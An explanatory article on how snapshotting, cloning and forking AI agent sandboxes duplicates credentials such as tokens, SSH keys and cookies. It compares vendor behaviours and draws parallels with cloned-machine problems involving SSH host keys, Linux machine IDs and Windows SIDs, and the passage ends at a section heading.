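# Duplicated credentials when AI agents are snapshotted, cloned or forked

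## What is copied when an agent is snapshotted, cloned or forked?

A duplicated credential is a password, token or private key that several running copies of the same software hold because they started from the same saved state. Administrators ran into this problem when they cloned office computers and virtual machines. It has returned with AI agents because the companies that host them now offer ways to save an agent mid-task and restart it, in some cases as a hundred copies with a single call. Every copy can log in wherever the original could, and the copies look like a single agent to the services they log in to.

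An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions as well as writing text. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model generates an action, the program executes it in a sandbox, and the model reads the outcome before choosing the next step. Most of a coding agent's actions are shell commands that install a package, edit a file or run the tests.

The sandbox is the isolated computer on which those commands run. Cloudflare's *Sandbox lifecycle* lists its usual parts: an identifier, a private filesystem and a dedicated Linux container, which is a group of processes with their own view of the files but a kernel shared with the host. Other providers, including Vercel, use a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The harness is the program that holds the instructions, calls the model and its tools, and records what a person has approved.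 OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* describes the harness and sandbox as two layers that can run on the same machine or separately. One reason it gives for separating them is to keep credentials out of the environment where model-written code runs.

An agent's state is everything needed to continue its work. A snapshot, or checkpoint, is a saved copy of that state at one moment. An instance is one running copy of the agent.

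People copy agents mainly to save time and to try alternatives. Dong and colleagues point out that in early text-only tasks, an agent could backtrack by cutting its prompt history. A coding agent that has run `rm` or `pip install` has changed a disk, and editing the prompt history does not undo that change. Search methods that explore several solutions therefore need snapshots of the machine. So does reinforcement learning, where each training step starts tens or low hundreds of sandboxes from one prepared state. Tensorlake's *I Forked One AI Agent Into 12 Workers* reports a test by Chew Loong Nian, a user of that company's sandboxes, in which setting up 12 workers from nothing took roughly 147 seconds, compared with about 45 seconds when he snapshotted one prepared agent and started the others from it. DeltaBox, a research system, forks up to 64 instances from one warm process at 0.55 to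 5.1 milliseconds each.

### Pause, restore, clone and fork

Vendors use "snapshot", "clone" and "fork" loosely, so the table gives each word one meaning. A is the original instance, and B and C are later ones.

| Operation | 10:00 | 10:05 | 10:10 | Running at 10:15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause and resume | A works | A stops and its state goes into storage | A continues under the same ID | A |
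| Restore | A works; a snapshot saves its state | A goes on working, then crashes | B starts from the state of 10:00 | B, without anything A did after 10:00 |
| Clone | A works | A snapshot saves A's state and B starts from it at once | A and B both run | A and B |
| Fork | A works | A snapshot saves A's state; B and C start from it | A, B and C each try a different approach | A, B and C |

Pausing a sandbox doesn't create a second holder of a credential. *Sandbox snapshots*, from E2B, another sandbox host, describes pause and resume as one-to-one and snapshots as one-to-many, because any number of new sandboxes can start from one snapshot. Tensorlake's *Suspend vs. snapshot* makes the same distinction, comparing suspending to a pause button and a snapshot to a save file. Tensorlake resumes a suspended sandbox under its old ID, whereas a snapshot becomes a separate artifact that boots a new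 sandbox.

A restore is safe in this respect only if the old instance has stopped. Vercel's *Snapshot and Restore*, a lesson for developers, warns that a user may reconnect to a session that is still active while the harness restores a snapshot on top of it. Two virtual machines then run, one wasting money and the other still serving traffic, so the restore has unintentionally created a clone. The lesson recommends checking for an active sandbox before creating one.

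Tensorlake's clone command takes a memory snapshot of a sandbox and immediately boots a new sandbox from it. According to Tensorlake's *Snapshots*, the snapshot stays in storage until someone deletes it, so a secret copied from the original sandbox is now in both the snapshot and the clone.

Forking can copy a running sandbox many times at once. E2B's *Sandbox forking* describes a procedure in which E2B pauses the sandbox, captures its files and memory, resumes it, and boots up to 100 new sandboxes from that single capture. Each new sandbox gets its own ID and timeout, five minutes by default, while the original keeps its ID and expiry time. The new ID only labels the sandbox, so the files, loaded variables and running processes inside are still those of the original at the moment of the fork.

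### Credentials and identifiers

A credential is data that proves the right to act, while an identifier, such as a sandbox ID, hostname or session number, names something. Two instances that share an identifier will mix up their logs and billing, but a stranger who learns it should gain no access. In practice, an identifier becomes a credential whenever a service accepts it as proof, for example by opening a private page to anybody who knows a session number.

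Whether a copied credential works depends on its type and on what was copied with it. A bearer token works for whoever holds it, because the service checks only the token. With a key-bound token, the issuer (the service that created the token) ties it to a public key, and the sender has to sign each request with the matching private key. A thief who copies only the token from a log file cannot use it. But a snapshot may well contain both the token and the private key, in which case the clone can sign requests just as the original does. Key binding helps against cloning only if the private key is kept outside the copied state, in separate hardware or in a process on another machine.

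One example serves for the rest of the subject. A developer runs a coding agent in a sandbox and forks it, so that the original and two forks work at the same time on three fixes for one bug. At the moment of the fork the agent holds seven items:

- a repository token in an environment variable, with which it pushes code to a Git host;
- an SSH private key in a file, with which it logs in to a test server;
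- an OAuth refresh token in a file that a command-line tool wrote at login. OAuth is the standard by which a user lets a program act on an account, and the program trades the long-lived refresh token for short-lived access tokens;
- a browser cookie in the profile folder of the sandbox's browser, which keeps the agent logged in to a web dashboard;
- an API key for a payment service, which the developer pasted into the conversation;
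- a one-use approval token, which a deployment service issued after a person agreed to one release and which the harness keeps in memory until the agent uses it;
- a session identifier, which names the conversation in files and logs.

The first six are credentials. The harness in this example runs inside the sandbox and stores its conversation there, as a coding assistant on a laptop does.

### The layers of agent state

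The conversation is the layer closest to the model. In the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a session contains the user's prompts and every tool call, tool result and response, and the toolkit writes all of it to disk, according to Anthropic's *Work with sessions*. A secret enters the conversation when a user pastes it or a tool prints it, for example when the agent opens a configuration file that contains a password. In a long conversation, the harness may replace old messages with a summary. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, resumes such a session, it loads the summary and the later messages but not the messages it summarised, according to Anthropic's *Manage sessions*. A key pasted early in the session may therefore no longer reach the model, but it may still be in the transcript file.

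Long-term memory holds what the agent keeps between conversations. In Claude Code, it consists of notes that the agent writes for itself, which Anthropic calls auto memory, and a file of standing instructions that the user writes. The notes are ordinary files in a folder beside the transcripts, so a filesystem snapshot that includes that folder captures them. Forking only the conversation does not copy the notes, so the original and its forks continue to read the same ones. None of the seven items is stored in this layer. But if the agent had saved the payment key in its notes, the key would reach future sessions in that project even without a fork.

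A container image is a read-only filesystem prepared with the operating system and tools. The sandbox adds a writable layer on top, which holds the agent's changes. In E2B, a developer defines a template in code, and every build gives the same result, so a key is in the template only if someone put it there. An E2B snapshot captures whatever exists at that moment, including any keys that nobody remembered. In the example, it includes the SSH key, refresh token, cookie and stored conversation unless the developer removes or excludes those files first. Deleting a secret later does not remove it from earlier snapshots. DeltaBox, for example, makes a checkpoint by freezing the writable layer and placing a new one on top, so a file deleted in the new layer is still present in the frozen one.

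Process memory is the working state of running programs. In a warm agent, according to Dong and colleagues, it includes the Python interpreter, loaded indexes, tool context, open file descriptors (the operating system's handles for files and connections) and helper threads. It also includes environment variables, because the system gives each process its own copy at startup. Environment variables are a common way to deliver secrets, and Cloudflare's *Environment variables* recommends them for secrets as well as configuration and runtime settings. OpenAI cautions users of its hosted sandboxes that agent-generated code can read these variables, and tells them to put real secrets in a vault outside the sandbox. A process snapshot also captures anything a program has decrypted or received but never saved to disk, such as an SSH key unlocked with a passphrase, a fresh access token, or the approval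 token in the example.

Many popular ways of saving an agent keep its files but lose its running processes. In the comparison by Dong and colleagues, these include Git worktrees, plain directory copies, Docker commits and disk-volume snapshots. CRIU, a Linux tool for freezing and reviving processes, saves the processes but not the files. The researchers argue that an agent needs both at once. Restoring only the files leaves the live process with contents in memory that are no longer on disk, while restoring only the process leaves it working with files that have since changed. The same mismatch can affect a login, with a new token in memory and an old one on disk.

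The outermost layer is the whole virtual machine. A snapshot of it copies all of the guest's memory, including the agent's processes, every other process, and the kernel with its network settings and the internal state of its random-number generator. It doesn't always include the disk. Dong and colleagues classify a bare snapshot from Firecracker, a widely used microVM program, as saving process state without the filesystem, because the disk has to be snapshotted separately. E2B and CubeSandbox, two services in the same comparison, save both process state and the filesystem.

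### What sandbox products copy

Tensorlake offers two types of snapshot. The default, a filesystem snapshot, saves only files and restores them with a cold boot, so programs start afresh. A memory snapshot also saves memory and running processes, and restores everything as it was. When restoring a memory snapshot, the user cannot change the image, the processor and memory allocation, the startup command or the secrets, which all come from the snapshot. If a developer replaces a leaked token on Tuesday and then restores Monday's memory snapshot, the sandbox gets Monday's token. Old credentials may also return after a sandbox is terminated, because Tensorlake lets users restart it for 48 hours and uses the most recent snapshot if one exists.

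A Vercel snapshot saves files and installed packages but not running processes. By default, Vercel takes one every time a session stops, so a developer may have dozens of snapshots without having asked for any. Vercel's *Snapshots*, updated in August 2026, gives a default expiry of 30 days after last use. Starting a sandbox from a snapshot resets the clock, and the developer can choose any period from one day to ten years or switch expiry off. Snapshots outlast the sandbox they came from. The newer programming interface in Vercel's *Fork a named sandbox*, dated November 2026, has a default expiry of seven days and keeps only the latest snapshot. E2B keeps paused sandboxes indefinitely. Expiry removes only the stored copy. It does not revoke an SSH key or affect instances that have already started.

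Whether a copy includes environment variables depends on where the product stores them. Codina Segura, Lienard and colleagues (2026) announced in July, in *Vercel Sandbox supports forking*, that a fork inherits the source's environment variables. The repository token is therefore copied even though Vercel's snapshot does not contain process memory, because Vercel keeps the variables as configuration and copies the configuration. Vercel's *JS SDK Reference* also describes this inheritance, and adds that a developer can replace the whole inherited set by passing a new one, or clear it by passing an empty set. The November page, however, implies that the fork function in Vercel's developer toolkit does not copy the variables automatically. Until Vercel reconciles its pages, a careful developer would state the variables explicitly on every fork. A Vercel fork of a running sandbox also starts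 from the last saved snapshot and misses unsaved changes, so its files can hold an older token than the one the source is using.

CodeSandbox makes the opposite choice, according to its *Environment variables and secrets*, and withholds a virtual-machine sandbox's environment variables from every fork. Because those variables sit in the memory of running processes, CodeSandbox also doesn't clone the memory snapshot, which makes forks slower. Settings in a `.env` file, a text file of variables, are copied, and CodeSandbox suggests using one for values that are not secret. Daytona takes a middle course for agents built with OpenAI's toolkit. When a saved sandbox resumes, the client program reapplies environment variables from outside the saved workspace, so the developer could in principle supply a different token then.

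### What conversation forks copy

In coding assistants and agent frameworks, forking copies the conversation, often without copying the machine it runs on. A fork in the Claude Agent SDK copies the history into a new session with a new ID. It does not branch the filesystem, according to Anthropic, so edits by a forked agent are visible to every session in the same directory. Claude Code's `/branch` command copies the transcript and switches the running program to the copy, Anthropic explains. Because the program keeps running, it keeps its environment variables. OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, also clones the conversation into a new thread with a new ID and leaves the original transcript untouched, according to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*.

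The credentials in these cases are shared more than duplicated. Three forked conversations on one laptop read the same SSH key from the same file. A remote server cannot distinguish them from three cloned machines that each have their own copy of the file, but the owner can change the key for all three conversations by replacing one file instead of three.

LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents as graphs of steps, saves checkpoints as the steps run. LangChain's *Use time-travel* explains that a fork creates a new branch from an old checkpoint and leaves the original history intact. The branch reruns only the steps after the checkpoint, including any calls to outside services, so it may repeat a request the original already made, using whatever credential the program supplies.

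The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting code editors to coding agents, has a draft method for forking a session. In the November 2026 revision, the agent copies the session's history and returns a new session ID, while the editor supplies the working directory and the list of tool servers afresh. The revision also lets the editor fork from an earlier point, and the agent then copies only the history up to that point. Someone who pasted a key by mistake could fork from just before the paste and get a conversation without the key.

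Whether a fork inherits approvals given to the original depends on the product. *Session Management in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that resuming a Codex session restores the approval state along with the transcript. Claude Code restores most permission modes when a user resumes from a terminal, but the user must re-enable the mode that skips permission checks. LangGraph prompts the person again whenever a branch reaches a step that waits for human input.

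Some systems fork both levels together. Temporal, a company whose software lets long-running programs resume after crashes, describes a fork for OpenAI's agents that pauses the original agent, snapshots its workspace and starts a new agent with the same files and conversation. The new agent can run with a different sandbox provider, which puts any SSH key in the workspace on a second company's servers.

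### The seven items in each kind of snapshot

The table applies these rules to the example agent. The process column assumes a tool that saves running programs but not the disk, and the last column assumes a snapshot of both memory and disk.

| Item | Conversation fork | Filesystem snapshot | Process snapshot | Whole-machine snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository token in an environment variable | No | No, but the host may copy it from stored settings | Yes | Yes |
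| SSH key on disk | No | Yes | Only if a program has loaded it | Yes |
| OAuth refresh token in a file | No | Yes | Only if a program has loaded it | Yes |
| Browser cookie | No | Yes | Only if the browser is running | Yes |
| API key pasted into the conversation | Yes | Yes, in the stored transcript | Yes, while it is in the loaded conversation | Yes |
| One-use approval token in memory | Only if the harness saves approvals with the session | No | Yes | Yes |
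| Session identifier | No, the fork gets a new one | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The pasted API key is the only credential that a conversation fork is certain to copy, and it is also the one that a secrets manager is least likely to have on record. A filesystem snapshot copies five of the seven credentials, and a Vercel-style fork adds the repository token from its settings. Only a snapshot that includes memory duplicates the approval token, the one credential in the list designed for single use.

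Forking a conversation replaces the session identifier, because the harness handles the fork as a new session. If the machine is forked instead, the identifier is copied unchanged, because the platform issues a new sandbox ID but does not track the identifiers that programs inside the sandbox set for themselves.

Several cells change if the harness runs outside the sandbox, as OpenAI's design allows. The pasted key, the approval token and the session identifier are then on another machine, and forking the sandbox copies them only if the agent has also written them to the workspace. Forking the conversation still copies the pasted key.

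## What happened when cloned computers shared SSH keys, machine identifiers and Windows SIDs?

For decades, administrators have installed an operating system once and copied the disk to other computers, because this is much quicker than installing it on each one. They call the disk they copy a golden image or a template. Copying causes problems if somebody has already booted the template, because an operating system generates many of its keys and identifiers during installation or the first boot, and every copy starts with the same values.

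An administrator writing on Habr, a technology site, set up an Ubuntu server as a virtual machine, installed SSH, a monitoring agent and the private-network program WireGuard, then shut the machine down and made 100 full clones. Each clone had its own network-card address, IP address and hostname. Ping, SSH and monitoring all worked normally, and the monitoring dashboard listed 100 hosts. But when the administrator ran a script that logged in to every clone, it showed that all 100 had the same machine ID, SSH host key, root-filesystem identifier, cloud-init instance ID and WireGuard key.

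### SSH host keys

SSH is the standard way to log in to a remote Linux machine. The SSH key in the example agent's sandbox is a user key, which the agent uses to prove to a server who is logging in. A host key is a key pair stored on the server that lets the client verify which server it has reached.

Most clients accept host keys by a rule called trust on first use, described in runZero's *How to detect SSH key reuse*. On the first connection, the client has no record of the server, so it shows the user a fingerprint (a short hash of the server's public key) and asks whether to continue. If the user accepts, the client stores the public key in a file named `known_hosts` and stops asking, according to Oracle's *Working With known_hosts*. On every later connection, the server must prove that it holds the matching private key. If the server presents a different key, the client warns the user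 and disables password login so that a fake server cannot collect the password, according to IBM's *Host key checking*.

This protection fails once a second machine holds the private key. Suppose a company clones servers A and B from one template, and an attacker breaks into A and copies its host key. The attacker then redirects traffic meant for B, for instance by hijacking B's address, and answers with the copied key. An employee who connects to B gets no warning, because the key matches the one in `known_hosts`. If the employee types a password, the attacker has it. runZero, which makes network-mapping software, found some form of password login on about 92% of the SSH endpoints it surveyed. If each server had its own key, the attacker could have impersonated only A.

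A stolen host key doesn't let an attacker log in to anything. It doesn't let them decrypt recorded traffic either, because SSH encrypts each session with a separate key. To impersonate the server, the attacker also needs some control over the network between client and server. A few administrators share host keys on purpose. *What are SSH Host Keys?*, a guide for SSH users, strongly advises against this in general but accepts it in some computing clusters, where users may not care which of several machines answers.

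The best-documented software fault of this kind involved cloud-init, a program that configures Linux machines when they first start in a cloud. cloud-init detects a new machine by the instance ID the cloud supplies, and can then replace copied SSH host keys with fresh ones. In *CVE-2018-10896 cloud-init*, Khramov reported to Red Hat in May 2018 that the keys were not replaced on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7. Every virtual machine he started from an image built with Packer had the same host keys. Red Hat's package had turned off the deletion of old keys, probably, Khramov thought, because a separate service called sshd-keygen already generated keys. But sshd-keygen could not distinguish a new machine from an old one. Ubuntu and SUSE let cloud-init handle the keys.

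Moppert pointed out in *cloud.cfg.tmpl should not include "ssh_deletekeys: 0"* that the cloud-init project had the same setting in its own default configuration, copied from Fedora's package. *CVE-2018-10896*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), lists versions 0.6.2 and newer as affected and notes that clones of a template could impersonate one another. The project removed the setting in version 18.4. Red Hat rated the bug as low severity and released its fix for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 in September 2020, more than two years after Khramov's report. The new default helps only machines created after the update, so clones that were already running kept their shared keys until somebody replaced them.

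A hosting company can make the same mistake for all its customers at once. For *Journeys in Hosting 1/x*, Kristoff (2025) scanned the addresses of LightNode, a virtual server host, and found 30,183 SSH servers with only 1,228 distinct host keys. A server normally has two or three keys of different types, so he would have expected 60,000 to 90,000 distinct keys. The 29,776 servers with RSA keys, the most common type, shared 478 distinct keys. One key, from LightNode's Ubuntu 22.04 template, appeared at more than 10,000 addresses.

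Repeated keys don't always mean clones, because one machine can answer at several addresses. Researchers who map the Internet use repeated keys to work out which addresses belong to the same machine. *Pushing Alias Resolution to the Limit* (2023) does this partly with SSH identifiers, and acknowledges that factory-default keys can mislead the method. Kristoff considered this explanation, but he had also tested LightNode configurations himself and found that the keys depended on the template, with one set for Debian 11 and another for Debian 12.

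Anyone who rents an Ubuntu 22.04 server from LightNode therefore receives a private key that thousands of other customers' servers still use. Kristoff considered an attack fairly improbable because it would also require hijacking a server's address. He tried to contact LightNode and China's national computer emergency team but got no answer. Customers can fix their own servers by generating new host keys. Shared keys also come from sources other than LightNode. In a limited audit of its own data, runZero found more than 350 host keys shared by unrelated environments, and thousands more on the wider Internet. It often traced them to vendors that had generated keys while building an operating-system image.

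### Leaked keys in container images

Container images can spread keys in the same way, because every container starts with the files in its image. Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets Revealed in Container Images*, searched 337,171 images from Docker Hub, the largest public registry, and from private registries that were open to the Internet. After filtering out test secrets, they found 52,107 private keys and 3,158 API secrets in 8.5% of the images. About 30% of the private keys came from layers in which the image's creator had installed an OpenSSH server, which automatically generates host keys during installation. Everyone who downloads such an image gets the same host keys, whereas installing the server separately on each physical computer gives each one its own.

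The researchers then looked for these keys in 15 months of Internet scans by Censys, a company that records the public keys servers present. By October 2022, 275,269 hosts were using 740 of the leaked keys, up from 243,419 at the start of the period. Of these hosts, 213,573 were web servers, which use private keys with TLS certificates (browsers check these to confirm a site's identity), and only 240 were SSH servers. The images contained 11,942 SSH host keys, but few containers need an SSH server because Docker has its own command for opening a shell in a container.

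Pagani and Ivanov (2026) made a newer measurement for the security company Binarly in *Containers Don't Keep Secrets*. They searched the images in more than 90,000 Docker Hub accounts, including for secrets that a later layer had deleted, and ran their own Internet scan for matching keys.

| Service | Hosts using a leaked key, October 2022 | Keys | Hosts using a leaked key, 2026 | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
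| Web (HTTPS) | 213,573 | 515 | 79,307 | 442 |
| SSH | 240 | 77 | 99,853 | 99 |
| All services scanned | 275,269 | 740 | 200,262 | 583 |

The SSH figure is about 400 times as high as in 2022, but most of the difference has little to do with containers. Roughly 80,000 of the 99,853 hosts use one of two known keys from Internet access devices, the Huawei EchoLife BM626 and the Ubee EVW3226. Many matches came from ssh-badkeys, a reference collection of compromised keys that was present in the scanned images, so a match with it does not show that a device got its key from a container. More likely, a manufacturer put the same key into many units, making the same mistake in firmware that LightNode made. That leaves at most about 20,000 SSH hosts whose keys might have come from an image, out of 19.6 million that responded to the scan.

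The lower web figure does not show that practice has improved, because the teams chose different images and scanned in different ways. Many of the most frequent web matches in 2026 involved expired certificates, which reduces the immediate danger. One exception was a key associated with the Realtek RTL9607C chip, which 8,145 endpoints used with certificates that were valid at the time of the scan.

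Counts of secrets found in images need even more caution than counts of hosts. In *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026), a scanner flagged at least one secret in 76.9% of images, but only about 0.3% of its detections were plausible credentials. Pagani and Ivanov tried the API credentials they could test safely. Of 98,816 unique candidates of all types, they confirmed that 199 worked, including 81 for OpenAI, Hugging Face or Anthropic. The true number of usable secrets was probably higher, since they could not test every type and some tokens had expired between publication and the test.

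A shared key still works after it is discovered, so someone has to revoke or replace it. For web servers, a certificate authority vouches for the key and can revoke the certificate. Researchers from Google and GitGuardian, a company that detects leaked secrets, found 2,600 certificates that were still valid in September 2025 although their private keys had leaked. They emailed 600 organisations and heard back from 54. They reported 2,200 of the certificates to the certificate authorities, which revoked most of them within 48 hours. Most SSH servers have no such authority, so their owner has to generate new keys on every clone. Users who connect afterwards may get the same warning that an attack would cause.

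### The Linux machine ID

Most Linux distributions use systemd to start the machine and manage its services. systemd keeps a 128-bit identifier in `/etc/machine-id`, written as 32 hexadecimal characters. The ID is usually generated at random during installation or the first boot and doesn't change afterward. It is not a credential, but the Linux manual page *machine-id(5)* tells developers to treat it as confidential. A program that needs a stable name for the computer should hash the ID with a key specific to that program, so that nobody can recover the original. Hashing doesn't distinguish clones that share an ID, because the same program computes the same hash on each of them.

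In *machine-id is not reset when instance-id changes*, Basak described starting two virtual machines from one golden image and finding that they received the same IP address. Computers request addresses through a protocol called DHCP, and the DHCP server records which client has which address. systemd-networkd, systemd's network program, derives the client identifier in its request from the machine ID, which the two clones shared. The server in Basak's test, dnsmasq, therefore treated them as one client and gave both the same address.

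The 100 clones in the Habr experiment also shared a machine ID but received 100 different addresses, presumably because the network there identified clients by something else. Brett Holman, replying to Basak on the cloud-init project's bug tracker, said that NetworkManager, another common network program, avoids the conflict by default in versions after 1.15. He did not expect systemd to do the same, because a different client identifier would only hide the duplicate machine ID.

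Basak wanted cloud-init to replace a clone's machine ID, as it does host keys. Holman declined because every service that uses the machine ID would have to wait for the replacement, which could slow the boot and cause different bugs on different distributions. Another participant, Chad Smith, added that a changed instance ID doesn't reliably indicate a clone, since some clouds also change it when a customer adds or removes a network card. Cloud-init also can't read the new instance ID until the network has started, and by then the machine may already have requested an address with the old machine ID.

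Whoever builds the image therefore has to make sure that each machine gets its own ID. According to the manual page, an image for several machines should contain an empty `/etc/machine-id` file or none at all, and systemd then creates an ID during boot. If the file is missing, or contains only the word "uninitialized", systemd also treats the boot as the machine's first and runs any services reserved for a first boot. If the file is empty, systemd skips those services. The manual page recommends an empty file because it also works when the disk is read-only. The systemd project's guide to building images recommends removing the file or writing "uninitialized" into it, which suits machines that still have to set themselves up.

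Clearing that one file may not be enough. Before systemd generates a random ID, it looks for an older copy in `/var/lib/dbus/machine-id`, and if the image still contains one, every clone gets the template's ID back. The guide also lists other files that an image builder should remove:

| File | Reason to remove it |
|---|---|
| `/etc/machine-id` (or reset it) | Software commonly derives IPv6 addresses and temporary network-card addresses from it |
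| `/var/lib/systemd/random-seed` | Every clone would feed the same data into its random-number generator |
| `/loader/random-seed` on the boot partition | Same problem, where the image uses systemd's boot loader |
| `/etc/hostname` and `/etc/machine-info` (optional) | They carry further identifying information |
| `/var/lib/systemd/credential.secret` | It protects the stored credentials of services, and clones would share it |

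The last file is a secret. Removing it leaves the machine unable to read any service credentials it encrypted earlier, so somebody has to supply them again.

The guide's list covers files that belong to the operating system's startup software, but not SSH host keys or other programs' private data. In the Habr experiment, the administrator also deleted the host keys, ran cloud-init's cleaning command and set WireGuard keys to be created during each new machine's setup. A second count of the 100 clones then found 100 different values for each of these items. The filesystem identifier needed separate treatment, because the boot configuration may refer to it and a careless change can stop a machine from starting. Its duplication caused no visible trouble until the administrator attached two cloned disks to the same recovery machine, which made the identifier ambiguous.

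No command can find every such value, since any program may write an installation ID or key somewhere under `/var/lib`. The Habr article suggests comparing the disk before and after a service first starts, and inspecting any new file that survives a reboot and later identifies the host. These methods all rely on the clone booting. An agent resumed from a memory snapshot does not boot, so its running programs keep the old values even if someone has deleted the files.

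### Windows SIDs, from 1997 to 2009

A SID, or security identifier, is the number Windows uses to identify a user, group or computer when deciding who may open a file. Windows Setup creates a machine SID for each installation, with three randomly generated parts. Windows forms each local account's SID by adding a number to the end of the machine SID, such as 500 for the built-in Administrator and 1000 or higher for accounts that people create. If two computers have the same machine SID, Alice's account on one may have the same SID as Bob's account on the other.

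Sysprep, Microsoft's tool for preparing an image, avoids duplicate SIDs by removing the installation's identity, so that each copy generates a new machine SID when it first boots. In the 1990s, Sysprep did not support changing the SID of a computer that already had applications installed, so Mark Russinovich wrote NewSID in 1997 to do this. Tools like NewSID generated a new machine SID, searched the disk and the registry (the Windows settings database) for the old one, and replaced it wherever they found it. Microsoft did not support this method because a tool might miss some instances of the old SID and leave a mixture of old and new ones.

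Russinovich retired NewSID on 3 November 2009 and gave his reasons in Microsoft's *The Machine SID Duplication Myth (and Why Sysprep Matters)*. Reports that some Windows components failed after people ran NewSID had led him to ask what harm a duplicate SID did. He could not think of any, and neither could the Microsoft security and deployment teams he asked.

Russinovich argued that a duplicate machine SID doesn't give a user of one computer access to another, because Windows doesn't use the connecting computer's machine SID in a remote login. Suppose Bob's and Alice's computers have the same machine SID. To log in to Alice's computer, Bob has to give the name and password of an account on it, or of an account in a domain that it trusts. (A domain is a group of computers with centrally managed accounts.) Alice's computer then looks up the account's SID in its own database or gets it from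 the domain controller, the server that manages the domain's accounts. The duplicate would give Bob Alice's rights if her computer instead accepted his local SID from his computer and used it to decide which files he could open. Russinovich also pointed out that some built-in accounts, such as Local System, have the same SID on every Windows computer, which would be a major security hole if a SID alone gave access.

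He made one exception, for domain controllers. A new domain takes its SID from the machine SID of its first domain controller, and later controllers adopt the same one. An ordinary member of the domain must not share that SID, so cloning a member and the first controller from the same unprepared image causes a conflict.

Joining a domain gives a computer a separate SID for its account there. When a reader asked about cloning a computer that had already joined, Russinovich agreed that the copies would share this domain SID and cause problems. Other readers blamed the machine SID for faults, and in several cases he replied that another copied value was the cause. One such value is the ID that Windows Server Update Services, which distributes updates in a company, keeps for each computer. One reader reported that cloned Windows XP computers could take over each other's domain accounts if somebody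 gave two of them the same name. The reader suspected the duplicate machine SID, but the anecdote doesn't establish the cause.

Russinovich's article still told administrators to run Sysprep, because it resets other values that software expects to be unique. Microsoft's support policy also continued to require Sysprep.

### The Windows change of August 2025

Nearly 16 years later, Windows updates caused computers cloned without Sysprep to reject one another's logins. The updates were released from 29 August 2025 onwards for Windows 11 versions 24H2 and 25H2 and Windows Server 2025. *Windows 11 24H2 RDP, SMB, and printer sharing fail after KB5065426* (Bernier, 2025) describes a typical case, in which the cloned workstations at Bernier's company could no longer reach each other by remote desktop or share files and printers. People could still log in at the keyboard and connect from servers.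 Trying other accounts, including a domain administrator's, did not help.

Microsoft (2025) confirmed the problem in an October support notice. Users might see repeated password prompts or a message rejecting valid credentials. Failover clustering, in which one server takes over from another, could stop with an "access denied" error. The change also affected commercial products that depend on cloning. Citrix acknowledged that its provisioning system produced virtual desktops with duplicate SIDs. Broadcom's *Duplicate SIDs Cause Authentication Failures* warned VMware users that older documentation might suggest duplicates affect only local accounts and computers outside a domain.

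Microsoft's aim was to close a way around User Account Control, not to restrict cloning. User Account Control is the Windows feature that gives an administrator's programs ordinary rights until the administrator approves more. A program could try to get those extra rights by logging in to its own computer over the network, which Microsoft calls loopback authentication. Windows detects such logins and removes the extra rights. It uses a machine ID to recognise that a computer is authenticating to itself (Ajmani, 2026, *Hardening administrative actions*).

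Before the change, Windows generated a random machine ID at every boot. An attacker could therefore keep a login ticket, restart the computer and use the ticket afterwards. Its ID no longer matched the computer's, so Windows missed the loopback and did not filter the rights. Since August 2025 the machine ID has had a per-boot part, which changes at every restart, and a cross-boot part, which stays the same. Windows can now recognise an old ticket of its own:

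| Per-boot part | Cross-boot part | What it normally means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The computer is logging in to itself | Windows filters the extra rights |
| Different | Different | Another computer is logging in | Login proceeds as usual |
| Different | Same | The ticket dates from before a restart, or somebody has altered it | Windows refuses the login |

Two clones produce the third result because their per-boot parts differ after separate boots, but their cross-boot parts were copied from the same template. Windows records event 6167 in the log of the computer that received the login, with the message "There is a partial mismatch in the machine ID." The original text listed only manipulation or a different boot session as possible causes, so it probably did little to help administrators whose file sharing had just stopped. A later version, reproduced by Windows OS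 Hub, adds cloning without Sysprep as another possible cause.

The machine ID in this check is different from the machine SID that Russinovich wrote about, and neither is related to the Linux file. Microsoft's explanations often don't distinguish between the two Windows identifiers. Its October notice attributes the failures to duplicate SIDs. An earlier article, Microsoft's *Strengthening administrator protection and Kerberos authentication* (2025), describes the change as a SID that now stays the same across restarts, then explains it in terms of the machine ID. Machine SIDs have always stayed the same across restarts, so that description fits only the new part of the machine ID. Ajmani also refers to duplicate SIDs, but the mechanism he describes depends on the two parts of the machine ID, and he doesn't explain whether Windows derives the cross-boot part from the SID. A duplicate SID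 is still a useful warning sign, because a computer that has one has probably never been through Sysprep.

This makes it hard to say that the change refuted Russinovich. He had argued that Windows at the time did not use another computer's machine SID in permission checks, and a new check on a different value doesn't contradict that. The change does undermine the conclusion many people drew from his article, that they could leave clones as they were. Administrators who had followed his advice to run Sysprep had nothing to repair.

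Ajmani tells the others to rebuild the affected computers from scratch with a properly prepared image, and warns that removing an existing clone from its domain and running Sysprep on it is not enough. Microsoft first offered a group policy that temporarily switched off the new protection. In 2026 it replaced the policy with a registry setting, available only to customers who open a support case and agree to rebuild their clones before the workaround expires at the end of 2027. While the setting is on, Windows allows the logins but records event 6168, a warning that someone could use a manipulated ticket to gain administrator rights.

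Some of the people affected never cloned anything. A commenter on Ajmani's article complained that Dell's refurbished-computer business was selling cloned machines with duplicate SIDs to small companies, and that these companies then had to pay $400 for a support case to get the workaround. Her comment is the only evidence cited here, but a buyer would have had little reason to check a machine's SID before logins failed.

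### When a duplicate becomes dangerous

A copied secret is dangerous immediately, without any later software update. Once LightNode gave two customers the same host key, either could in principle impersonate the other's server. The fault produced no symptoms, which helps explain how it could reach more than 10,000 addresses. Ordinary health checks won't reveal duplicate secrets, so administrators have to look for them deliberately.

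A copied identifier is harmless until some software relies on it being unique, which can happen when an administrator chooses a different DHCP server or a vendor changes a security check. Running the clones for a while without trouble shows only that nothing installed so far has needed the value to be unique. Later software may need it, and Microsoft's experts could not foresee in 2009 what the company would build in 2025.

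## Why do clones repeat random numbers, and what does a generation identifier fix?

If an administrator cleans a template properly, each clone generates its own SSH host key at first boot. But a machine resumed from a memory snapshot doesn't boot. It continues with the saved state of its random-number generators, so two clones that each generate a key after the restore can end up with the same one.

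### How a generator comes to repeat itself

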